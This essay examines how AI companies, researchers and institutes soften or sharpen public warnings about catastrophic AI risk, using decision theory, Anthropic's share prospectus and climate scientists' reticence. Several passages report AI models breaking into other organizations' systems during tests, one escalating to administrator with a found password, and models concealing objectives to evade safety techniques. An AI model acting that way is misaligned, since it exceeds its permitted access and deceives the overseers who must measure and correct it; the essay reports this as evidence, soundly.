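# How fear of seeming alarmist shapes what AI organizations say publicly about risk

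## The warnings, the people who give them and how they have been received

Some people who build, study, oversee or fund artificial intelligence believe it could cause mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. They have to decide how much of this to say publicly. Many have feared that if they said all of it, they would seem alarmist and lose credibility, funding or the attention of government officials.

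### What people fear

The dangers fall into two broad groups, loss of control and misuse. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control when regaining it would be extremely costly or impossible. This would require a system that is able to undermine human control, tends to use that ability, and has been deployed somewhere it has the access to do harm. The tendency could come from misalignment, meaning that the system has goals its developers or users did not intend. The main concern about misuse is that people will use AI to make biological or chemical weapons. Several developers added safeguards to the models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons. The report, whose evidence stops in December 2025, judged that current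 systems could not yet cause a loss of control. Some of the behaviour it describes has since occurred outside the laboratory. According to *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (Veiga, 2026), OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had hacked into the servers of the startup Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had hacked into three other organizations during testing. People had switched off some of the guardrails in these cases.

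Nobody knows how likely an AI catastrophe is, and experts' guesses, known in the field as "p(doom)", cover nearly the whole range from 0 to 100%. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, collected several: 99.99% from the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, 10% to 25% from Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and from Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, only that doom is a lot less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, offered 10% to 20% and told CNN that anyone who gives such a number is making a wild guess. Survey results depend heavily on the question. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that 1,321 researchers, asked in 2023 for the probability of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, which a minority with high estimates pulled up.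 A team at University College London instead asked over 4,000 researchers what worried them most about AI, and described the answers in Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* as showing little concern about an existential threat. Both results can be right, since a person may put extinction at 5% and still worry more about something else. Some of the spread may also come from unfamiliarity, as *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts had encountered few of the core concepts of AI safety.

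### Who gives the warnings, and what they can lose

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable AI models. A company that tells the public its product might kill people can lose customers, and it can also lose political access if the government dislikes the message. It also invites the awkward question Goudarzi (2023) asked in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*: why release and keep improving a technology that its makers fear so gravely?

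Academic researchers and nonprofits have less to sell, but they can lose professional standing. A scientist's career depends on the judgement of other scientists, who for most of the field's history found talk of machine takeover a bit embarrassing. The two nonprofits that mattered most in the events of 2023 were the Future of Life Institute, founded in 2014, and the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco.

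Government institutes test AI models and advise ministers, who also control their budgets and remits. The best known is Britain's AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute. Its staff share the secretariat of the *International AI Safety Report* with Mila, the Quebec AI institute that Yoshua Bengio founded. The report seems written to be acceptable to many governments. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers, and the report makes no specific policy recommendations. In a foreword, the British minister for AI looks forward to "security, opportunity and growth", although the report goes on to discuss human extinction. This doesn't prove that anyone toned the report down, but many readers could have objected to a blunt sentence before it was published.

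Funders rarely issue warnings themselves, but their choices decide who can afford to, and their reputation affects how the people they pay are seen. Much of the philanthropic money for work on AI catastrophe has come from donors close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good possible with given resources. The largest of these donors is Coefficient Giving, known until 2025 as Open Philanthropy. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, a critique of the 2023 survey with the 5% median, mentions the movement and the complaint that its preoccupation with speculative futures distracts from discrimination, privacy and labour rights. Grantees who publish an estimate of extinction risk can expect readers to look up who paid for it.

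The categories leak. Bengio is a professor, chairs a report that governments commissioned, and signed both of the famous texts of 2023.

### From science fiction to the front page

The warning that people could lose control of intelligent machines is about as old as the computer. Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that machines would eventually take control from humans, and within a decade the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that intelligent machines would pursue their own objectives and people would be unable to stop them. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good described a machine that could design better machines and so leave human intelligence far behind, and noted that people seldom made this point outside science fiction. That remained mostly true for another forty years. In 2009 the main American association of AI researchers convened a panel at Asilomar, California, to consider the field's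 long-term future. Its members were generally sceptical that people would lose control of intelligent machines on a large scale. Eric Horvitz, who had commissioned the panel as the association's president, signed the extinction statement in 2023.

The press took up the subject in 2014. That summer the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book on how a machine far cleverer than people might come about and why it might be hard to control. In December the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence could spell the end of the human race. Newspapers often illustrated the story with the metal skeleton from the *Terminator* films. The picture misrepresented the argument, which was that a very capable system could be dangerous if it pursued a badly chosen goal, even without malice or a robot body. Researchers who wanted to discuss the problem now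 had to deal with this publicity too. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter with a mild request for research to make AI "robust and beneficial". Two months later Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

### The two texts of 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and a stronger model, GPT-4, the following March. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), usually called the pause letter, is dated 22 March 2023, days after GPT-4's release. Its signatories called on all AI labs to immediately pause the training of any system more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not act. Labs and independent experts were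 to spend the time writing shared safety protocols for outsiders to audit. The signatories also asked lawmakers for measures including new regulators, legal liability for harm and public money for safety research.

The institute's staff wrote the letter in consultation with Bengio, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell and the heads of several nonprofits. By the end of March, the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter* (2023) reported over 1,800 chief executives and over 1,500 professors among the signatories, and the number of signatories eventually reached 31,810. Someone shared the letter on social media before the embargo ended, pranksters added false names, and some real signatories publicly qualified their support. The institute replied that it did not expect everyone to agree with every word. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign,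 and none of the three companies paused.

Two months later, on 30 May, the Center for AI Safety released its *Statement on AI Risk*, a single 22-word sentence declaring that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. This time the heads of all three companies signed, as did Hinton, Bengio and more than 350 others at the outset. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted that the leaders of Meta, where LeCun was then chief AI scientist, had not signed.

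The organisers explained in a short preamble why the text was so brief. It "can be difficult to voice concerns" about the most severe risks, they wrote, and they hoped to overcome that obstacle and create common knowledge of how many experts shared the worry. With common knowledge, each person who is privately worried knows that the others are worried too, and that the others know it, so nobody has to speak up alone. The organisers did not say in the preamble how much of the difficulty came from fear for one's reputation.

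The pause letter was less direct about the danger than the May statement, but it asked for more. It never used the word "extinction". Instead it posed a series of questions that moved from propaganda and lost jobs to nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", and then to "loss of control of our civilization". Its demand was concrete and expensive. The May statement did use the word "extinction", but it asked nobody to do anything in particular, so a chief executive could sign it and go on training models. The signatures of the company heads therefore show that they were willing to say "extinction" in public, alongside respected peers and at little cost to their business. The signatures are weaker evidence of what those executives would say or do if it were expensive for their companies.

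The statement drew enormous attention, and reactions were split. Governments were already starting to act. TIME's report on the statement mentioned a coming meeting of the G7 countries on technical standards and the European Union's draft AI Act, and noted that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had called for global regulation while pushing back against the European version. In November Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where governments commissioned what became the *International AI Safety Report*. But Goudarzi, writing on the day of the statement, classed the idea of machines turning on people among "science fictionish possibilities". She quoted the linguist Emily Bender, who accused "AI bros" of pointing at a monster to distract everyone from data theft, energy use and bias. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, had tried to head off that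 objection in the press release by also calling for action on present harms. In March the Future of Life Institute had responded to the related charge of feeding hype. It said that AI was already competitive with humans at many tasks, but conceded that it might be wrong about how far the technology would go.

### Backlash and return

Warnings about AI met more political resistance from 2024. In September that year Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers of the largest models take precautions against catastrophic harm. Opponents of such measures were by then widely using "doomer", a mostly dismissive label for someone who thinks an AI catastrophe likely. In February 2025 the American vice president, JD Vance, told a summit in Paris, a successor to the one at Bletchley, that he had come to talk about AI opportunity and not AI safety.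 Giving warnings had become riskier for companies and institutes that needed Washington's goodwill. People outside government still signed public appeals. The Future of Life Institute's call that autumn for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, gathered 134,015 names, more than four times as many as the pause letter.

The warnings resumed in July 2026, this time from inside the frontier AI companies, where 1,171 employees, including OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned of "a real risk" that AI research done by AI would outrun people's ability to understand or control the results, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately slowing such research. The wording is careful and does not mention deaths.

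The warnings in September were blunter. *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’* (Chivers, 2026) reported that Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, had resigned publicly. Evan Hubinger, the company's head of alignment science, wrote on X that "AI could kill all humans" and put the chance above 10% within the next decade. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who was joining OpenAI's board at the time, saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026).

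The coverage was more respectful than in 2014. *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (Axios, 2026) linked the numbers to the past year's leaps in autonomy and hacking ability, and observed that researchers speak a "probabilistic dialect" unfamiliar to most people. The article also printed estimates from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts. They estimated that, on the current course, the chance of catastrophic harm between 2025 and 2030 was 21% from cyberattacks and weapons and 21.5% from AI with dangerous capabilities.

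Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objected that Hubinger's 10% sounds scientific but has no data behind it. This is a fair criticism of the number, and Hinton had said much the same about his own, but it is a weaker argument against the claim that the danger is real. Her column also shows how a figure can change when it is repeated, since Hubinger's "within the next decade" becomes "by 2030" a few lines later.

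President Trump played down the need for his administration to check AI development but accepted that some regulation was necessary. The public wanted more restraint than he did, and the poll in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans favoured slowing development but not stopping it. More than half of the AI researchers in a November survey favoured slowing or stopping work at the frontier, according to *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026).

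## When a warning is alarmist and when it is softened

Shendruk complained that Hubinger's 10% conveyed more than anyone knows. One could make the opposite complaint about *Pacing the Frontier*, which refers to "a real risk" but does not mention deaths, though some of its signatories may well expect them. A statement is alarmist if it conveys more danger than the speaker's evidence supports, and softened if the speaker knowingly conveys less.

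### One scale for both faults

Suppose an engineer has evidence for a 5% chance that a dam will burst this winter and drown the town below it. She would be alarmist if she announced that the dam is going to burst, and she would be softening the warning if she said only that her team is keeping an eye on some seepage. Telling the townspeople that they have a one in twenty chance of drowning would frighten them badly, but it would not be alarmist, because it matches her evidence.

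Someone who warns that a dam has a 5% chance of bursting this winter may turn out to be mistaken. If her estimate came from a faulty gauge and the dam was sound, her warning was wrong, but it still conveyed what her evidence supported when she spoke. If the gauge was accurate and the dam holds, she wasn't wrong, because a dam with a 5% chance of bursting holds 19 times in 20. The dam may also hold because somebody listened to her and drained the reservoir. But a man who dreams that the dam will burst and tells everyone it is certain is being alarmist, even if it bursts the next day.

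Whether a warning is softened depends on what the speaker believes, and people's beliefs don't always match their evidence. If the engineer believes the risk is 50% when her evidence supports 5%, and she says 5% because she is afraid of looking foolish, she has softened her view but given the town the right number. If she had said 50%, she would have been sincere but alarmist.

The scale is harder to apply to AI than to dams. Nobody can say exactly what probability the evidence supports, so a wide range of estimates can't fairly be called alarmist or softened from the number alone. The extremes are easier to judge. Justifying Yampolskiy's 99.99% would take evidence against nearly every way things might go well, and justifying a promise that nothing can go wrong would take equally strong evidence in the other direction. The danger a statement conveys is vague too. "Could" can mean anything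 from one in a million to better than even, and listeners also consider how bad the harm would be and how soon it might come, which is why Shendruk's mistake about the date made Hubinger's estimate more alarming.

### How likely a danger has to be

A warning can be right even when the disaster will probably not happen. Decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty, gives a simple rule for when. Let a precaution cost C, let the disaster cost L, and let p be the probability of the disaster if nobody takes the precaution. Assume for now that the precaution works completely. People who take it lose C for certain. People who don't take it lose L with probability p, which comes to pL on average. The precaution is the better choice when pL is greater than C, or in other words when

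p > C/L.

If a precaution costs C = 1 and prevents a loss of L = 100, it is worth taking when the risk is above 1%. A 5% risk is well above that threshold, since the precaution then prevents an average loss of 5.

Suppose someone gives ten such warnings about ten unrelated dangers, each with a true probability of 5%. The chance that none of the disasters happens is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60%, so she will probably have no disaster to point to even though she was right all ten times. The people who took her advice spent 10 to avoid an average loss of 50, but in most cases they will see only the 10 they spent. She would have to give fourteen warnings before at least one disaster became more likely than not.

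This quiet record is only weak evidence that she exaggerates. Someone who says 5% whenever the evidence supports only 0.5%, which is below the threshold, would give ten warnings without a disaster about 95% of the time. Ten quiet outcomes are therefore only about 1.6 times as probable if the warner exaggerates as they are if she is careful. A listener who started out thinking the two equally likely should end up about 61% confident that she exaggerates. Real listeners may be less patient, and experiments on false alarms have studied this.

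Unlike the precaution in the formula, a real one may remove only part of the risk. If it removes half, the threshold doubles, to 2% in the example. The threshold also depends on what the warner wants people to do. For the one-sentence statement of May 2023, C was close to zero. The signatories of the pause letter needed a higher probability to justify their demand, or good reason to think a pause would remove much of the danger.

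Warnings about AI taking over are mostly repetitions of one warning, so if the people repeating it share a mistaken assumption, they are all wrong together. But Turing's 1951 prediction and Hawking's 2014 warning don't count as failures, because neither man gave a date that has since passed. Warnings of extinction also can't be publicly vindicated, because if they came true, nobody would be left to acknowledge it.

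### Price's low bar and the objection to it

As L grows, C/L shrinks, so a worse disaster calls for precautions at a lower probability. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price, 2023) turned this into an argument about who bears the burden of proof. Huw Price, a philosopher and former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, started from the philosopher Heather Douglas's observation that sensible people guard more carefully against the worse mistake. Emergency doctors try hard not to send anyone home with a heart attack, and accept that they will keep in many patients who turn out to be fine. Criminal courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent, which is why the prosecution bears the burden of proof.

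Price applied the same reasoning to AI. If people wrongly dismiss a danger of extinction, eight billion people could die, whereas taking a false alarm seriously does far less harm. So it should take little evidence to raise the possibility and a great deal to dismiss it. His main target was a 2023 editorial in the journal *Nature*, whose editors urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday" and described the warnings as fearmongering. Price argued that the editors could not have had the expertise to dismiss the warnings with the certainty that the stakes required, though he did not argue that the warnings were correct. As a crude upper limit on acceptable risk, he suggested commercial aviation's rate of about one serious accident in ten million flights. A critic who is 99.9% sure that AI won't kill everyone still leaves a one in a thousand chance that it will, which is ten thousand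 times that limit.

Price's main historical example is the space shuttle *Challenger*. On the eve of its launch in January 1986, engineers at Thiokol, which supplied its booster rockets, argued for hours against launching because the cold could make the rubber seals fail. A NASA official said he was appalled by their recommendation, Thiokol's managers overruled them, and seven people died. The physicist Richard Feynman later found that NASA's engineers put the risk of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100, while its managers said they were aiming for 1 in 100,000. Before *Challenger*'s last flight, shuttles had flown 24 times without such a loss, which may have made the engineers' figure look alarmist. But even at a risk of 1 in 100 per flight, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row is 79%.

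Price argues that people should speak up at a lower probability of harm, but what they say should be just as accurate. A researcher whose evidence supports a 1% risk should raise the alarm and say 1%. If she says 50% because so much is at stake, she is being alarmist.

The main objection is known as Pascal's mugging, after a thought experiment in which an unarmed mugger promises his victim an astronomical reward for handing over his wallet. However small the chance that the mugger is telling the truth, he can name a reward large enough to make the offer look worthwhile. Similarly, if L has no limit, C/L can get arbitrarily close to zero, and someone without good evidence could justify any precaution by describing a big enough disaster.

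Price accepted this as a reasonable point. He replied that in practice we have to rely on the expertise of the people raising the concern, and that in any case the probabilities experts give for an AI disaster are very far from tiny. I think this reply mostly works for AI.

The 2023 survey's median estimate of 5% is high enough to justify a precaution even if the loss, L, is not astronomical. But this reply depends on numbers that Hinton called wild guesses, so critics who distrust the numbers have no reason to accept it. Price answered that the Thiokol engineers had no large trials to go on either, and that decision-makers often have only expert judgement. That is true, although, as he acknowledged, those engineers had designed the system they were worried about.

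Price also said little about C. His low bar is most convincing for cheap precautions such as research and testing. A long halt in AI development could itself cause deaths by delaying new medicines, so the risk would have to be more probable to justify one.

### Five ways to soften a warning

Take an invented case. The head of safety at an AI company believes there is a 10% chance that the company's next model will escape human control and kill a great many people. She can soften this in at least five ways:

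- Milder words: she says that the model "may present novel safety challenges".
- A nearer hazard: when a journalist asks what worries her most, she talks about criminals who use AI to write scam emails.
- Hedging: she says it is much too early to know whether such models could be dangerous at all, although she settled on her 10% after years of work.
- Omission: she publishes twenty pages on how her team tested the model and never brings up loss of control.
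- Different audiences: she tells her colleagues "10%" over dinner, and the next week tells a committee of senators that the industry is managing the risks responsibly.

A fact-checker might find nothing wrong with the scam emails or the twenty pages, because every sentence in them could be true. Omission is especially hard to establish, since every text leaves out most things and an omission gives the checker no sentence to object to. An outsider is most likely to catch her when she tells two audiences different things, but only if someone at the dinner talks.

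None of these habits softens a warning by itself. A researcher who is unsure should hedge, and one who thinks fraud is the more urgent problem should talk about fraud. It is also normal to give senators less detail than engineers, but doing so softens the warning if the senators come away thinking the danger is smaller than the speaker believes it is.

### Working out why somebody spoke softly

Suppose a chief executive says only that advanced AI "raises important safety questions". He may be afraid of seeming alarmist, or he may have real doubts, as do many researchers who distrust abstract arguments about machines nobody has built yet. He may have been more worried once and changed his mind. He may want to sell the product, his lawyers may have chosen the words, or he may believe the worst and not want to start a panic. His statement would be the same in every case, but we would expect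 to find different evidence elsewhere depending on which explanation is true.

| Reason for the soft wording | What he says in private | What would make him blunter in public |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of seeming alarmist | More danger than in public | Respected people saying it first |
| Real doubt | Much the same as in public | New evidence |
| Changed belief | Much the same now, more danger in the past | New evidence |
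| Commercial interest | More danger than in public | Customers or investors who reward candour |
| Legal advice | More danger than in public | A new duty to disclose |
| Wish not to cause panic | More danger, at least to officials | Something useful for the public to do |

The best evidence of why a speaker softened a warning is the speaker's own admission, because only the speaker has direct knowledge of the motive. But people often make these admissions years later, when the view they kept quiet about has become respectable, and timidity is a more flattering motive to admit than greed. An admission carries more weight if the speaker made it at the time, or if it makes the speaker look bad.

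The next kind of evidence is a comparison of what someone said in private with what they said in public during the same period. A large gap shows that they softened their public statements, and it makes real doubt or a change of belief unlikely, but it doesn't show which of the other four motives they had. If the executive emails a friend "10%", his motive is still unknown unless he adds that he can't say so publicly without sounding like a crank, which would also be an admission of it.

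Timing is weaker evidence. If a company's language grows milder in the month after an election, and nothing new has come out about the technology, incentives probably contributed. But customers, lawyers and officials tend to react to the same events, so it is hard to tell which of them influenced the company. The company may also have changed its mind for good reasons that month.

Statements that people make under a legal duty are the weakest evidence of what they believe, because the law gives them a reason to disclose dangers they don't take seriously, even though it also punishes them for lying. Anthropic's share prospectus is a good test of this claim.

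### What Anthropic told investors

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must first register them with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the financial regulator, and list the risks to investors. The rule, as published on FindLaw, requires companies to discuss the "material factors" that make an investment speculative or risky, and discourages listing generic risks that could apply to any company. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October.

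Anthropic's IPO filing devoted 93 of its 335 pages to risk factors, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026). *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) put the section at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing, and called the warnings the wildest in the history of such offerings. The warning that made the headlines was that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

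Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion after a close reading. He thought Anthropic was "downplaying the danger quite a lot", since it mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice. Both views can be right. Mills was comparing Anthropic with other companies that sell shares, and the language is extreme by that standard. This section compares warnings with what the speakers believe, and on that comparison Mowshowitz has the better case.

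*Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (ABC News, 2026) quotes the full sentence, which begins "Concerns have been raised both within our organization and by other researchers" and also lists regulators, policymakers and others in the industry. Their concern is that sufficiently advanced AI could pose these risks if people developed and ran it without appropriate safeguards. Anthropic told investors that some people are worried, but did not say whether its management agrees or give a probability or date. It also made the danger conditional on a lack of safeguards, although it conceded elsewhere in the filing that its own safeguards are incomplete and have not always worked.

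Anthropic's leaders have been more definite outside the prospectus. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) compares the filing with Amodei's public estimate of 10% to 25%. Ortutay reports that Amodei warned in September that, in as little as six months to a year, an AI might be able to direct many agents to seize control of the whole internet. If those statements reflect what he believes, the sentence in the prospectus is a softened version of his view.

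The reason for this wording is less clear. Legal advice is an obvious candidate, as lawyers from two outside firms appear on the cover of the filing, and a claim that people have raised concerns is much easier to defend in court than a forecast. Mowshowitz suspected a commercial motive, that Anthropic wanted to claim a grand mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal company. Fear of seeming alarmist would also fit the wording, though it can't have been overwhelming, since the filing does use the word "existential". Amodei's own taste may have played a part. *The Adolescence of Technology*, his January 2026 essay, called for facing the risks "squarely and without illusions" but also for avoiding "doomerism", by which he meant both the belief that doom is inevitable and a quasi-religious way of thinking about AI risk. Someone with those views might choose restrained language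 without doubting the danger.

The State of AI, a news site, published an argument that the prospectus does more than earlier warnings to show that Anthropic's management takes extinction seriously. On this view, talking about existential risk had few consequences for Anthropic and even helped its brand, whereas a risk factor is a legal representation about what management believes could go wrong. Critics call the earlier talk "doom marketing", according to Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026).

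Liability mostly pushes companies towards saying more. *Nobody Can Read the Prospectus* (Levine, 2026) describes what usually happens: after something bad happens and the share price drops, shareholders sue because nobody told them about the risk, and the company wants to be able to reply that page 73 of its disclosures did. Levine added that this defence doesn't work very often. Still, preparing it takes little effort, and the warning itself seldom gets a company into trouble. *Recent cases clarify when risk disclosures trigger liability*, by the law firm Katten, quotes a federal court's remark in 2024 that successful fraud claims based on the text of such warnings are "relatively uncommon".

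Lexis Practice Advisor, a guide for practitioners, observed that under an earlier version of the SEC's risk-factor rule, companies often tried to disclose "every imaginable risk factor". The SEC amended the rule in 2020 and hoped that disclosures would become more specific and possibly shorter, according to an article in the National Law Review. *Disclosing Risk Factors in Municipal Securities Offerings* (2023), from the National Association of Bond Lawyers, notes that cities and other public borrowers may choose to disclose facts the law doesn't require, to manage legal risk, as long as this would not mislead a reasonable investor.

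The headline phrase can reveal little about what a company's leaders believe. Suppose, using invented numbers, that leaders who take extinction seriously would include the phrase 99% of the time. Leaders who think the idea is nonsense might still include it 90% of the time if their own researchers had been warning of extinction on social media, because leaving it out would look bad in court. Finding the phrase would then multiply the odds that the leaders are serious by only 1.1. With other numbers, the multiplier would still be small as long as sceptical leaders had good reason to include the phrase.

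Fear of lawsuits may explain even the word "existential". Human extinction would leave no shareholders to sue, but the same passage is useful in lesser disasters, such as an accident that kills some people or a panic that brings in strict new laws. One reason to doubt this explanation is that other companies have not written anything similar. The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026) reported that few if any public companies had ever suggested that their technology could cause human extinction, and that SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, gave only about 38 pages to risk factors. This is only weak evidence that Anthropic's management is unusual, because SpaceX also sells rocket launches and a page count doesn't show what the pages contain. Prospectuses from other frontier AI companies would make a better comparison.

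The timing doesn't settle the matter either. The phrase was already in a draft that Reuters reviewed in late September, so Anthropic did not add it at the last minute. But by then Coxon had resigned and Hubinger had published his estimate, and the lawyers may have been reacting to those events. Anthropic had first filed confidentially around the start of June, and if that filing also contained the phrase, the September warnings can't have prompted it.

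The less quotable parts of the filing are better evidence because they concern things that have already happened. Mills reported Anthropic's disclosure that four of its models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. One used a password it had found to become an administrator, then collected more credentials, changed settings and opened somebody's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks. According to Nolan, the company also told investors that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that this may reduce its ability to measure how well aligned they are. These admissions give outsiders some of the evidence on which an estimate of the probability of extinction would rest, though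 they don't reveal anyone's own estimate. Managers who thought the danger was nonsense would have had no reason to invent these admissions. They would also have had a good legal reason not to present what had already happened as a mere possibility, since a federal appeals court in 2023 let shareholders sue Facebook for describing the misuse of user data as hypothetical after it had occurred.

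## Why bodies of experts tend to understate a danger

Some climate scientists believe their profession plays down bad news, a tendency they call scientific reticence, even though scientists who assess a danger for the public usually have no shares to sell and no investors who might sue them. Climate research is a good place to test this idea because many of its projections can already be compared with what happened, which isn't yet possible for predictions of an AI catastrophe.

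### What held Hansen's colleagues back

In a lawsuit that car manufacturers brought against California's air regulator, the manufacturers' lawyer questioned James Hansen, then the head of NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies, about his assertion that the sea would probably rise by more than a metre this century if greenhouse gas emissions kept growing. The lawyer challenged him to "name one" glaciologist who publicly agreed. Hansen couldn't, although he had sensed deep concern in his conversations and emails with the relevant scientists.

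Hansen (2007), in *Scientific reticence and sea level rise*, gave several reasons for scientists' silence. He called one the "John Mercer effect". Mercer had warned in 1978 that burning fossil fuels could destroy the West Antarctic ice sheet and raise the sea by several metres. It wasn't obvious who was right, but Hansen noticed that people treated the scientists who called Mercer alarmist as more authoritative, and he believed that those who preached caution got more research money. After Hansen published a paper on the likely effects of fossil fuels in 1981, the US Department of Energy reversed a decision to fund his group and criticised parts of the paper. Hansen also said that journals accept papers more readily if they are "larded with caveats".

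Hansen's best evidence comes from a conference in the late 1980s, after he had told Congress that human-made warming was under way. Participants told the journalist Richard Kerr that in a secret ballot most of them would say the warming was probably there. It bothered them that Hansen was telling Congress "things that we are reluctant to say ourselves". They admitted this at the time, even though it didn't flatter them. But they were talking about whether warming had begun, and on ice sheets Hansen had only his impressions. He conceded that he could not see how to prove that glaciologists were holding back.

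Hansen was also defending his own view that unchecked emissions were nearly certain to raise the sea by several metres within about a century. His illustrative figure of five metres assumed that the ice sheets' contribution would double every ten years, a rate he said he couldn't prove. Some glaciologists may have kept quiet simply because they thought he was wrong. A 2019 post on the climate scientists' blog RealClimate pointed out that anyone with a dramatic theory can use the idea of reticence to discount every scientist who disagrees.

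### How the projections turned out

Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013), in *Climate change prediction*, looked for firmer evidence. They collected published comparisons of past projections with later observations, mostly for the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that sums up climate research. These were the main results:

| Projection | What happened | Verdict |
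|---|---|---|
| Temperature, 1990 report | Less warming than projected | Too high |
| Sea level, 1990 report | A smaller rise than the median projection | Too high |
| Temperature, the three later reports | Warming close to the projections overall | About right |
| Sea level, 2001 report: under 2 mm a year | 3.3 mm a year from 1993 to 2006 | Too low |
| Arctic summer sea ice, models used for the 2007 report | Less ice than in the worst case | Too low |

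"Climate change prediction: Erring on the side of least drama?" noted that no IPCC projection had counted the greenhouse gases that thawing permafrost could release, although permafrost holds more than twice as much carbon as the atmosphere. The paper concluded that climate scientists' projections are usually either accurate or too low, the tendency its title describes.

The pattern is weaker than that conclusion suggests. The four reviews behind most of the comparisons all covered sea level and used many of the same observations, so they are closer to one finding than to four. The result also depends on giving less weight to the 1990 report, whose projections were too high for both temperature and sea level. Still, the comparisons give very little support to the accusation that Brysse and colleagues set out to test, which was that climate scientists habitually exaggerate.

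### Restraint as a professional habit

Some of the scientists whom Brysse and colleagues interviewed between 2008 and 2011 attributed understatement to fear of critics. Jonathan Shanklin, one of the discoverers of the Antarctic ozone hole, suggested that scientists' best guesses for many climate scenarios had been worse than the ones they put in the IPCC report. He said that if you cry wolf too often, nobody believes you anymore. Neil Harris, a chemist who had contributed to two of the reports, thought that the treatment of Ben Santer had made others more cautious. Industry had "absolutely vilified" Santer for leading the 1995 chapter that attributed global warming to human activity. Shanklin and Harris were describing their colleagues, which is weaker evidence than if they had admitted to understating risks themselves, but they knew the process well.

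The four researchers thought fear was only part of the explanation, because the IPCC draws on scientists from all over the world and the low projections began before some of the worst attacks on climate scientists. They put more weight on the qualities scientists admire in one another, such as objectivity, restraint and dispassion. The prospect of a very large rise in sea level provokes an emotional response, and most scientists feel that emotion has no place in their work. So they ask for more evidence before accepting an alarming result than a dull one. A scientist who seems overexcited can also lose the trust of her peers, regardless of how the press covers her.

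In the 1980s, many palaeontologists resisted the idea that a meteorite had killed the dinosaurs, partly because it was so dramatic. They were under no political pressure, and no industry stood to lose if the idea was true. Dale Russell, a palaeontologist who took part in the debate, wrote that a typical colleague would prefer whichever hypothesis fitted the data with "minimum astonishment".

Conventional statistical practice also makes experts more likely to understate a danger. Researchers commonly require 95% confidence before they report an effect, which protects them from announcing effects that don't exist but makes them miss some that do. This standard is sensible when a missed effect only delays a journal article, but less sensible when the missed effect is a flood. It also conflicts with Price's argument that people should need less evidence to raise a concern when more lives are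 at stake.

A scientist can report exactly what she thinks and still understate a danger. If she demands stronger evidence for dramatic conclusions than for mild ones, she may never come to believe a dramatic conclusion that the evidence supports. Shanklin described a different case, in which people privately expected worse than they published.

Critics may affect what scientists think as well as what they publish. Stephan Lewandowsky, a cognitive scientist at the University of Bristol, worked with Oreskes and three others on *Seepage* (2015), which concerns the way contrarian arguments get into the language of the scientists who are rebutting them. They proposed three psychological causes:

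- Stereotype threat: a scientist worries about confirming the stereotype of the alarmist.
- Pluralistic ignorance: scientists wrongly suppose that few colleagues share their view.
- The third-person effect: people assume that propaganda influences others more than themselves.

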